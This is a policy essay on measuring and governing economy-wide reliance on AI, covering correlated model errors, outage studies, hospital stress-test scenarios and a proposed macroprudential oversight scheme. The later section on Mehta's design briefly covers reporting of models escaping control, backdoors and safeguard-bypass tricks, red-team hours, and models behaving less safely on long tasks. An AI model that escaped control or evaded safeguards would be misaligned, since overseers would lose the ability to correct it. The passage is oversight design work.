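On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. This market's score of 3,800 makes it about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal suppliers (10,000 divided by 3,800). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

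The score depends on which layer of the supply chain is measured. If the suppliers with 50% and 20% both rent their computers from one cloud company, and the supplier with 30% uses another, the cloud layer scores 70² + 30² = 5,800. Like any score based on market shares, the index cannot show whether customers rely more heavily on their suppliers than before, so an authority would have to read it together with exposure.

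The Ramp data are not enough to calculate the index properly, because they count customers rather than the amount of work each supplier does. They do show which model companies have the most paying customers. The share of businesses paying OpenAI rose until late 2025 and then levelled off. The share paying Anthropic rose sharply in early 2026, and by October more businesses were paying Anthropic than any other company Ramp tracks, according to FRED Blog.

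A change in the leading supplier within a year is reassuring because it suggests that businesses could still take on a new supplier quickly. But many businesses pay more than one supplier, and payment records don't show why. If 60 out of 100 businesses pay supplier X, 50 pay Y and 30 pay both, those 30 may be keeping one as a spare. They may also use X for programming and Y for customer service, in which case the failure of either would hurt them.

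A second supplier helps less if its model makes the same mistakes as the first. Hacker and colleagues distinguish this multi-model risk from the failure of one widely used model, but they offer examples rather than measurements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally likely wrong answers, two models that erred independently would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

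Some of this agreement may come from the test itself, since a misleading question can cause any model to err, and a mistake in the answer key would make models that answered correctly appear to share an error. Test questions also differ from most office work, and companies have since replaced these models. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that models from three suppliers give independent answers.

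The distinction matters most when one model checks another. Suppose a company uses one model to process 1,000 invoices and a second model, with the same error rate, to check them. The first model gets 50 invoices wrong. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model misses two or three of the 50. If it shares half of the first model's errors, it misses 25. The company then has a good fallback for an outage, because either model can do the work alone, but a poor one for errors. Fallback capacity therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of failure.

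### A steady rise leaves no gap

Even with good annual figures for exposure, authorities could not detect a steady rise in reliance by looking for a gap above the long-run trend, as they do with credit. The filter behind the credit-to-GDP gap fits a trend that balances closeness to the data against smoothness. If reliance grows in a straight line, the trend can follow it exactly without bending, so the gap is zero whatever smoothing parameter the authority chooses.

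The table continues the earlier example, with 60% of tasks using AI, half of them critical, and fallback capacity falling by 10 percentage points a year.

| Year | Fallback capacity | Exposure | Trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
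| 6 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Exposure quadruples, and the indicator never moves.

Measuring growth in exposure instead would not help much. In this example, exposure grows by 50% in the first year but only 14% in the sixth, so the growth rate falls as the danger rises. Greenwood and colleagues' method for credit compares growth over three years with its historical range. Exposure here rises by 0.09 in every three-year period, so no period would stand out.

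The real adoption figures have followed much the same pattern. From mid-November 2025 to early October 2026, before the latest change of wording, the Census series rose by 7.3 percentage points over 24 readings. A straight line fitted to the readings that Kent Applied lists rises by about 0.31 points per round, and every reading is within one point of it. The Basel Committee's formula for credit suggests no extra capital until the gap exceeds 2 points. That threshold has no special meaning for AI, and a year is far too short for such a calculation. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis recommend at least ten years of data. But the share of firms using AI rose by two-fifths in less than a year without visibly departing from a straight line.

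The indicator becomes misleading when growth slows, as it must once most work uses AI. If a measure of reliance rises from 10% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points a year and then reaches 55%, it is 5 points below the 60% that a straight-line trend would have reached. In the credit formula, a negative gap indicates no problem, even though reliance is higher than ever. The filter would bend its trend slightly towards the new figure, but the gap would still be negative.

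The Basel Committee removed the trend from credit so that slow growth would not affect a signal meant to detect booms. With reliance on AI, however, people are worried about the slow growth. A gap from trend could still detect a sudden rush, such as a year in which most of a country's insurers dismissed their claims staff, so it might be worth calculating as a supplement.

### No past crises and no common unit of loss

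A level of exposure also means little without a threshold for how much is too much. Economists could compare thresholds for credit by counting how many past crises each would have predicted, but they can't do the same for AI because there has been no economy-wide AI crisis.

When there have been no crises to miss, the usual method selects a threshold so high that it never gives a signal. Suppose an authority has 40 quarterly readings and no crisis. A threshold that produced four signals would have four false alarms, while one that produced none would have a perfect record. More data would not solve this as long as nothing went wrong, and if the harm were a gradual loss of influence, there might never be a date to test against.

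An authority could learn something from local outages by examining which organisations suffered most and what they had in common beforehand. But losing a chatbot for a day is a weak guide to losing many services for months, just as the mild recessions of the 1990s were to the 2008 crisis.

Credit losses also have a common unit, since a dollar lost on a mortgage reduces a bank's capital by as much as a dollar lost on a business loan. No such unit exists for comparing the harm when a hospital reads scans late, a court relies on an invented precedent or an advertising agency misses a deadline. If statisticians weighted activities by their contribution to national output, advertising could count for more than water treatment. They could instead use the number of people affected or how soon someone would be harmed, but each choice reflects a judgment about what matters, which governments would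 have to defend openly.

Rising reliance can also be beneficial. A rural clinic that uses AI to read scans, and never had anyone to read them before, has no fallback capacity, so the formula counts all this work as exposed. Yet if the AI failed, patients would be no worse off than before the clinic had it, unless another service had closed because of it. A city hospital that dismissed its radiologists would also have no fallback capacity, but its patients would have lost a protection they once had. Statistics should separate work that people used to do from work that nobody did before. Otherwise an authority might discourage some of the most useful applications of AI.

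### Fixed levels

The simplest alternative to a gap is a fixed threshold for exposure. In the table above, a threshold of 0.15 would give a signal in year 3, no matter how smoothly exposure had risen.

Lawmakers already set fixed thresholds for digital risks without waiting for a crisis to calibrate them. The EU's Digital Services Act puts special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a fixed amount of computation. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. Its threshold has at least one advantage for monitoring reliance, because it measures how many people use a service rather than how much computation went into training a model. Both thresholds are still somewhat arbitrary, and the number of users is closer to a measure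 of adoption than of reliance.

A less arbitrary level can start from the service that must continue. Suppose a hospital group reads 1,000 scans a day and 300 are urgent. It then needs a fallback capacity of at least 30%. If fallback capacity is falling by 10 points a year and training new radiologists takes three years, waiting until it reaches 30% would be too late. The group has to act at 60%, because capacity will keep falling while the new people train:

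action level = minimum needed + yearly fall × years needed to rebuild

This requires no past crises or trend, but somebody has to decide the minimum. An organisation that wanted to save money would have a reason to call few of its scans urgent. The minimum would also differ between services, since a library can manage without AI for longer than an ambulance service can.

### Measures of reversibility

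The time needed to rebuild the capacity to work without AI is worth tracking separately from present exposure. Hacker and colleagues include potential irreversibility among their four criteria for systemic risk, along with the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, and how it spreads through complex systems. A country where most organisations could return to manual work within a month can tolerate mistakes about AI much better than one where the same change would take ten years, even if the second country is no more exposed at present.

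Hiring and training are probably the best early signs, because they change before fallback capacity does. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring at Anthropic. Companies that use Claude heavily are not typical, and fewer junior hires can have other causes. But one would expect this pattern if organisations were keeping their current experts and training fewer successors.

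Employment statistics would be slow to show reliance on AI. In the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and decreases. Tabarrok reads this as good news about jobs, which it is. But if a company with 100 claims assessors uses AI instead of replacing the 5% who leave each year, it loses only two or three in six months, and its manager may well report no change. After ten years it has about 60 assessors left, none of whom learned the job recently.

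For critical occupations, authorities could collect data on the number of trainees per experienced worker, the time since staff last did the work without AI, and the time needed to train a replacement. Professional bodies and licensing authorities already hold some of this information for doctors, pilots and engineers. For other occupations, such as programmers or benefits officers, someone would have to start collecting it. None of these figures alone would prove there is a problem. For example, a shortage of trainees matters little in an occupation that society no longer needs, even as a fallback for AI.

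### Expert judgement

Some decisions about what is critical and how much risk is acceptable will still require judgement. Financial surveillance has always required it too, even with the credit gap and the IMF's models. But officials' judgement failed before 2008, so a panel of experts on AI would need some protection against the same errors.

The panel's membership would matter because people's expectations of AI differ with their position. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase. Anthropic found in June that the Claude users who delegate most are the most optimistic about what AI will do for their own work. A panel of executives and enthusiastic users might therefore miss what a ward nurse or a claims assessor could say about working without the system.

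The panel should publish each member's estimate, or at least the range. An average would hide a minority who saw serious danger, just as successive compromises could dilute a warning inside the IMF. Members should also make estimates that somebody can check, unlike "reliance on AI is a growing concern", which is too vague to be proved wrong. For example, they might estimate that a tax office could process 60% of its returns for a month without its AI model, which the office could test by trying it.

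## Testing what happens when AI systems fail or are withdrawn

An organisation can estimate how much of its work it could do without AI, but it only finds out when AI is unavailable. Outages and bans sometimes cut off access without warning. Researchers can also test people without AI after they have worked with it for a while, and authorities can stage an exercise in which AI fails or is withdrawn.

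### Outages and bans

An outage is useful to researchers because it affects all users at once, regardless of their skill or workload. People who choose to give up AI, by contrast, probably differ from those who keep using it.

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, the published version of the outage study that the FSB cited, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied outages in ChatGPT's first year. According to SMU, the Singapore university where two of them work, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares five-minute intervals inside and outside outages and finds a similar drop among small investors, whose trading volume fell by 5.6% and number of trades by 6.3%. The result held when He excluded days on which companies released news.

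These studies are good evidence that some investors used ChatGPT to trade, but not that they needed it, since they could wait for the service to return.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted longer, starting on 31 March 2023 and ending after four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in total, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its method, difference-in-differences, uses the other two countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. If Italian output had fallen by 4% while French and Portuguese output rose by 2%, the method would attribute a fall of about 6% to the ban.

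One study found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4%, measured by the projects they started and the code they contributed. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code increased by 9.6%. The drop in the use of new languages counts against the idea that AI always makes people learn less, although developers who start using a language with AI's help may not be able to use it alone.

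Studies of the first few days found something different. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that developers in organisations were about 50% less likely to release software on the first two business days of the ban, but recovered quickly. A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, while less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something on those two days. Bonabi and colleagues think that such a short window misses most of the effect, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. That is plausible, but the results clearly depend a lot on which developers and which kind of output a researcher counts.

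The ban also affected financial analysts. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italians issued fewer forecasts during the ban, especially those whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices of shares widened. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. This figure measures what investors feared when they did not know that the ban would end after four weeks.

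All this evidence comes from 2023, when ChatGPT was only months old. Few employers had dismissed staff because of it, and everyone who lost it had recently worked without it. The 6.4% is therefore closer to what developers gained from a new tool than to what they would lose after depending on it for years. Italians could also turn to other models or disguise their location, although Bonabi and colleagues found little sign that this affected the results.

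The Google Cloud failure of 20 October 2026, which disrupted Revolut and other British institutions, is more informative about how organisations differ. In *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, Neely (2026) traces it to a power problem in a single zone in London that also affected courts. Revolut's app and cards were still not fully working at 5 p.m. Its competitor Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank for such failures.

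### Doctors after a period with AI

Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera can use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Researchers can measure whether these doctors get worse at working without it by using their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared how often doctors found adenomas in examinations without AI during the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to help detect them. All 19 doctors were experienced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per thousand examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so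 chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small.

The study's weakness is that it did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients, the season or something else at the centres may have changed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this loss of skill.

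A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

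| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase for inexperienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. Neither group had clearly gained or lost skill by the end.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, and may have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine searching for them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this effect could disappear some time after the AI is withdrawn. Their experienced doctors also got no benefit from the AI, and people who never relied on a tool have little to lose when it is withdrawn. The trial was also fairly small. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error on the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so the trial cannot rule out a fall of five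 points.

Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, though their growing experience may have offset some loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better on later examinations than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

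The evidence does not support a general claim that AI makes doctors worse. It also covers only people who already had the skill or were being taught it, so it cannot show what happens to a hospital that stops training doctors for the task. The studies do show that a hospital should measure its staff's skill before it introduces AI, so that it has a baseline for later results.

### Official exercises

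In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee accused financial regulators of a "wait and see" approach and urged them to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that regulators were not running AI-specific stress tests of markets or cyber security at the time.

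The Bank of England rejected the accusation but largely accepted the idea. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that it was analysing a range of AI scenarios and adding some to its cyber and operational tests. The Bank was also working with foreign authorities to simulate AI trading agents and learn when they would all buy or sell together. She thought that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the financial system, but that the risks could grow quickly.

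The Bank of England already had a suitable kind of exercise. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a series of voluntary tests of how firms would cope if their systems failed. The 2022 test involved corrupted data in a payment system. One lesson was that firms need ways to limit the harm, such as giving customers credit, as well as another way to make the payment. The test that began in April 2026 covers the failure of a cloud company and other outside suppliers, and the Bank will publish general findings in summer 2027.

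The next test, in 2027, will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The industry simulated the failure of a global cloud company in October 2026, the month of the real Google outage, and authorities planned to rehearse in December how they would handle several AI-related incidents at once. Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the G7 finance ministers have approved similar discussion-based drills. The Bank of England is also considering AI turmoil for its next system-wide exercise but has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Its current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

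Exercises can reveal flaws in written plans. When firms rehearsed an attack on cables and satellites, their plans did not hold up, and in December the head of the Financial Conduct Authority warned that Britain was unprepared for attacks of this kind, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026).

Parliament's request has led to plans and some rehearsals, but not yet to published results from an AI stress test. Most of the scenarios involve attackers using AI or AI causing market panic. The cloud tests come closest to measuring reliance, but they are about finance, so a hospital or tax office would need its own test.

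### A two-week outage at a hospital group

Such a test can follow the same steps as a bank stress test. For example, the hospital group described earlier receives 1,000 scans a day, 300 of them urgent, and AI now reads every scan first. All the numbers that follow are invented.

In the scenario, the AI supplier fails for two weeks in January, when hospitals are busiest. Most outages so far have lasted hours, but testing one that short would show little.

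The next step is to measure how many scans the staff can read without AI. A hospital can test this directly, whereas a bank has to estimate its losses. For a week, the AI keeps running, but the staff cannot see its results until they have recorded their own. If they do not get to an urgent scan within an hour, the system shows them the AI's result so that no patient has to wait long. One day would be too short, since people can work at full speed for a day but not for two weeks. The group must also check accuracy, because a doctor who reads quickly but misses fractures has not kept the skill.

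Suppose the group's staff can read 240 scans a day, and it plans to send another 120 to an outside agency, for a total of 360. To pass, the group must read every urgent scan on the day it arrives. It passes, with capacity for 60 more scans a day.

But three other hospital groups of the same size use the same AI supplier and have the same plan. Together they expect the agency to read 480 scans a day, but it has only enough radiologists to read 160. Only an authority that has seen all four plans can discover this shortfall, as in the Bank of England's 2024 exercise.

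| Scans per day at one group | Its own plan | When all four call the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Read by its staff | 240 | 240 |
| Read by the agency | 120 | 40 |
| Total | 360 | 280 |
| Urgent scans | 300 | 300 |
| Urgent scans left unread | 0 | 20 |

The group now fails, with 280 urgent scans and all 9,800 of the others waiting after two weeks. If it can read 1,200 scans a day once the AI returns, the backlog shrinks by only 200 a day and takes about seven weeks to clear. A plan to switch to another AI supplier could fail in the same way if that supplier lacks the computers to take on everyone at once.

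Failing the test must have consequences, as it does for a bank, or hospitals will treat it as paperwork. The hospital group could be required to train more staff, or to pay the agency to reserve radiologists for it alone. Until it passed, it would not be allowed to cut more of the jobs its fallback depends on. These measures would cost money every year, as bank capital does, and the money would come from a budget that also pays for treatment. To pass, a hospital should therefore have to show only that it can keep doing the work that cannot wait.

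Hospitals would also have a reason to put their best radiologists on duty during the test. Choosing the week at short notice would make that harder.

### A shared model that is quietly wrong

The second scenario is harder to detect than an outage. An update makes the model miss ten small fractures a day at each hospital group, and nobody is told. After three months, about 900 patients at each group have gone home with an undiagnosed fracture.

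The examiners add ten old scans with known fractures to the daily queue and make the AI report them as normal. This puts no real patient at risk. They then count the days until somebody concludes that the model is at fault, which they could not measure by switching off the AI.

Suppose the group's radiologists recheck a random 5% of the scans that the AI has called normal. On average, they see one of the planted scans every two days. If they recognise half the fractures, they find one every four days. One or two would look like ordinary mistakes, so suppose nobody suspects the model until they have found five. That takes about 20 days, by which time a real fault would have affected 200 patients. If the radiologists have lost practice and recognise only one fracture in five, it takes 50 days, and a real fault would have affected 500 patients. With a pass mark of 30 days, the first team passes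 and the second fails, although both hospitals use the same AI and recheck the same number of scans.

After the fault is found, the first hospital may have to reread up to 20,000 scans without the model to find the 200 patients. At 240 a day, rereading all of them would take its staff 12 weeks if they did nothing else. The other three groups would need the same agency at the same time. They might all switch to another company's model, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the authority should run the planted scans through the likely replacement as well.

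For a tax office, this second scenario would probably matter more than the first. Most tax returns can wait two weeks, but a model that wrongly rejected a certain kind of deduction for three months could send false demands to thousands of people. The office would then need enough inspectors to reopen those cases while new ones kept arriving.

### When the AI works well

A hospital group that ran these tests every year would know how well it could cope with suddenly losing AI, and whether that ability was declining. If its staff read 400 scans a day without AI one year, 320 the next and 240 the year after, the drop would be a clear warning. At some point the group might refuse to run the test because working without AI had become too dangerous even for a week, and that refusal would also be a clear sign of reliance.

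But an organisation can pass every test while people decide less and less. Suppose the group keeps all its radiologists in practice, but AI begins to recommend which patients to scan, which clinics to close and whom to promote. The recommendations are good, and after a few years the managers approve nearly all of them without much thought. If the AI failed, the managers could make these decisions themselves, perhaps a little more slowly. A withdrawal test would show plenty of fallback capacity, because it measures whether people could do the work, not whether they still influence the result.

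Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, can occur without an outage or a faulty model, so a test built around a failure would not detect it. Testers can check whether a scan was read correctly, but there is no correct answer to check against when the decision is which clinic a town should keep.

A different experiment could reveal part of the shift. The managers could decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's recommendations, and the group could then compare the two. If the managers match the AI in 70% of these cases but approve 98% of its recommendations when they see them first, the AI is changing many of their decisions. This would not show that the change is bad, since the AI may know more. The experiment also could not distinguish managers whose judgement had come to resemble the AI's after years of working with it from managers who had thought for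 themselves and found that it was right, because both would agree with it almost every time.

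## Who would monitor reliance on AI, and with what powers

No authority compares organisations' fallback plans across a whole economy. Some proposals would model AI oversight on financial institutions, and governments have gained some powers over AI companies, but these mostly address dangers other than reliance on AI.

### A stability board for technology

In *The AI power paradox* (August 2023), the political analyst Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, called for "technoprudentialism", a mandate to reduce risks to global stability without choking off innovation. They wanted a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an arrangement between the United States and China to limit the spread of dangerous systems, and a Geotechnology Stability Board that would do for AI what the Financial Stability Board (FSB) does for finance.

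The AI board that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed would pool the expertise of national regulators, deal directly with the largest technology companies and respond to crises. If someone put an extremely dangerous model online, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has never had such a power, since its decisions are not binding. Bremmer and Suleyman admitted that governments lacked the political will for any of this, and did not explain why governments would give an AI board more power than they had given the FSB.

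Four months later, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) repeated the same principles in the IMF's magazine but left out the board. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body, made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an AI office, but did not propose a stability board. The UN has since set up the panel and the dialogue. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). So of the three institutions Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, only the scientific panel exists.

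### Mehta's reporting system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers a much more detailed design. Mehta argues that most work on AI safety is microprudential, because it examines one model or one release at a time. Nobody is responsible for noticing a danger that builds up at several AI companies at once, or for making sure somebody acts on it. Nobody had that second responsibility for British pension funds in 2018, when the Bank of England's committee identified the risk but no authority set limits.

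His reporting layer works in four steps:

1. Finders send in reports on a standard form. They include the companies' own evaluation teams, hired testers, outside researchers and government evaluators. They report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws such as backdoors.
2. A government coordinator ranks the reports by severity and checks whether other companies have reported something similar.
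3. The coordinator passes each report to a group of defenders. There are four groups, for cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models.
4. The defenders follow a plan they have agreed in advance, such as isolating a network or revoking access, and take extreme cases to the US National Security Council.

The second step is macroprudential, meaning that it looks for risks across companies. If the same trick for getting around safeguards works at two companies, each sees one incident, and only the coordinator sees that it worked at both. Archegos's banks were in the same position as those companies in 2021, when each bank saw only its own trades with the firm.

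Mehta proposes that the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, evaluate them. Neither can force companies to report incidents, so he suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

### Three measures and a worked example

The second layer decides how strict the safeguards on a model must be, as a bank's risk-weighted assets decide how much capital it needs. It uses three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

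ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, compared with the most widely deployed model.

Mehta gives the hypothetical example of Model X, a research agent that about 400 people use inside one company. It can also write code into a pipeline that feeds the company's products, which increases its reach. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The assessors put its autonomy at 0.70, but the company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the true figure could be from 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25.

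- Central estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵
- Cautious estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, and the rules use the cautious estimate, so Model X falls into it. Disclosing less widens the ranges and raises the score, which gives companies a reason to disclose more. Disclosing the agent's tools would not be enough to move Model X out of the tier, because even with autonomy fixed at exactly 0.70, the cautious estimate would be 5.25 × 10²⁵. The company would also have to show more precisely how far the agent reaches.

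The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

For each group of testers, h is the number of hours, ι (iota) is their independence and α (alpha) is their level of access. Alpha is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for the access an ordinary customer has.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
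|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for this tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The company's own team would need another 1,373 hours to close the gap. The national institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access, but only 412 with full access. The formula therefore gives companies a strong reason to open their models to independent testers, which is probably the design's best feature.

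The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Model X reliably refuses simple harmful requests but becomes less reliable during long tasks. It scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

As a result, the company has to restrict the agent's network connections and stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit. It also can't give the agent more users or tools, and has to pay for further independent evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta has not tried the system on a real model.

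Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks gamed their risk weights. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so that a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta similarly proposes a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach. Companies would disclose both their own score and the standard one so that auditors can examine the difference.

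### Important institutions and capability surges

Mehta would also create a tier of Systemically Important AI Institutions, modelled on the list of globally systemic banks. The tier would contain the leading AI companies and the largest providers of computing power. An institution would qualify because of its capabilities, its share of computing power or the number of other services built on it. Its requirements would depend on all its activities rather than on one model.

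He proposes an industry-wide Capability Surge Index to replace the credit-to-GDP gap. It adds up the ECAR of the leading models at these institutions and measures how fast the total has grown over a period of weeks to a few quarters. Two faster signals supplement it: whether models have crossed danger levels that the authorities announced in advance, and how steeply scores on tests of AI agents are rising. When the index is high, requirements tighten for everyone. The coordinator can depart from the index but has to explain its decision in public, as bank supervisors do with the credit gap.

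The requirements relax when AI progress slows. Mehta thinks that rules that visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government. He may be right for the dangers he has in mind, but relaxing the requirements would be a mistake for reliance. Organisations could rely on AI most during a pause in progress, because they stop waiting for the next model and reorganise their work around the one they have. Staff also keep retiring whether or not models improve.

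Steady growth is a problem for this index too. If the total grows by 10% every quarter, the index stays at 10%, although the total more than doubles in two years.

### Adapting the design to reliance

Mehta's system covers only AI that the companies use internally for research, testing and production. He chose this scope because companies usually use their most capable models before releasing them, and because few laws apply at that stage. He calls extending the system to released products "a natural second phase".

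That extension would still measure models rather than people's dependence on them. A small model that reads scans for half a country's hospitals would have a low ECAR because training it took little computation. Reach is also relative, like the scores of globally systemic banks. If a model has 10 million users and the most popular one has 100 million, its reach is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 if both double their users.

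An authority monitoring reliance on AI would have to replace most of the measurements while keeping the structure. The right-hand column shows one way to do this, which isn't part of Mehta's proposal.

| Mehta's design | A version for reliance |
|---|---|
| Reports from people who test models | Reports from suppliers on who depends on them, and from users on what they could do without AI |
| ECAR | Amount of critical work that would stop, in absolute terms |
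| CRTH | Hours that staff have recently worked without AI |
| ARS | Share of planted AI errors that staff catch |
| Systemically important AI institutions | Suppliers that critical services could not replace in time |
| Capability Surge Index | Fallback capacity compared with a fixed minimum |
| Limits on what a model may do | Trained staff, reserved outside help and limits on job cuts |

The "living wills" in which banks explain how they could be wound up would need little change to work for AI. Mehta wants AI companies to prepare similar plans for shutting down or retiring a model. He expects the plans to reveal hidden dependencies, since a company can't plan a safe shutdown without knowing who would lose the service.

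The word "buffer" fits reliance on AI better than it fits Mehta's own subject. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Capital works because it is in the same unit as the loss, and because later income can replace the money lost. Mehta's buffers are restrictions and tests, which can make an accident less likely but cannot absorb the loss from one. Fallback capacity absorbs a loss in the same unit. If an outage leaves 300 urgent scans unread each day, staff who can read 300 scans a day make up for it. But they cannot undo three months of wrong diagnoses, so this buffer works only for some failures.

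### Existing powers in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

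The law was written for other dangers, though. Hacker and colleagues point out that it counts a risk as systemic only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The code of practice that companies can follow to comply lists four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to consider risks to society as a whole, and the code treats a risk as worse if it is hard to reverse. A company could therefore examine reliance on its model, but the code does not specifically name reliance.

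Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model may stop counting as among the most advanced when newer ones appear, even if people use it exactly as before. This could end the special duties just when reliance makes them most necessary, because a hospital or tax office may build its work around one system and keep it for many years.

The UN's arrangements cover more countries but have no such powers. Its scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI was outpacing "governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met that July. UN secretary-general António Guterres came close to describing slow reliance when he said in his opening speech that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses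 Safety, Human Rights*).

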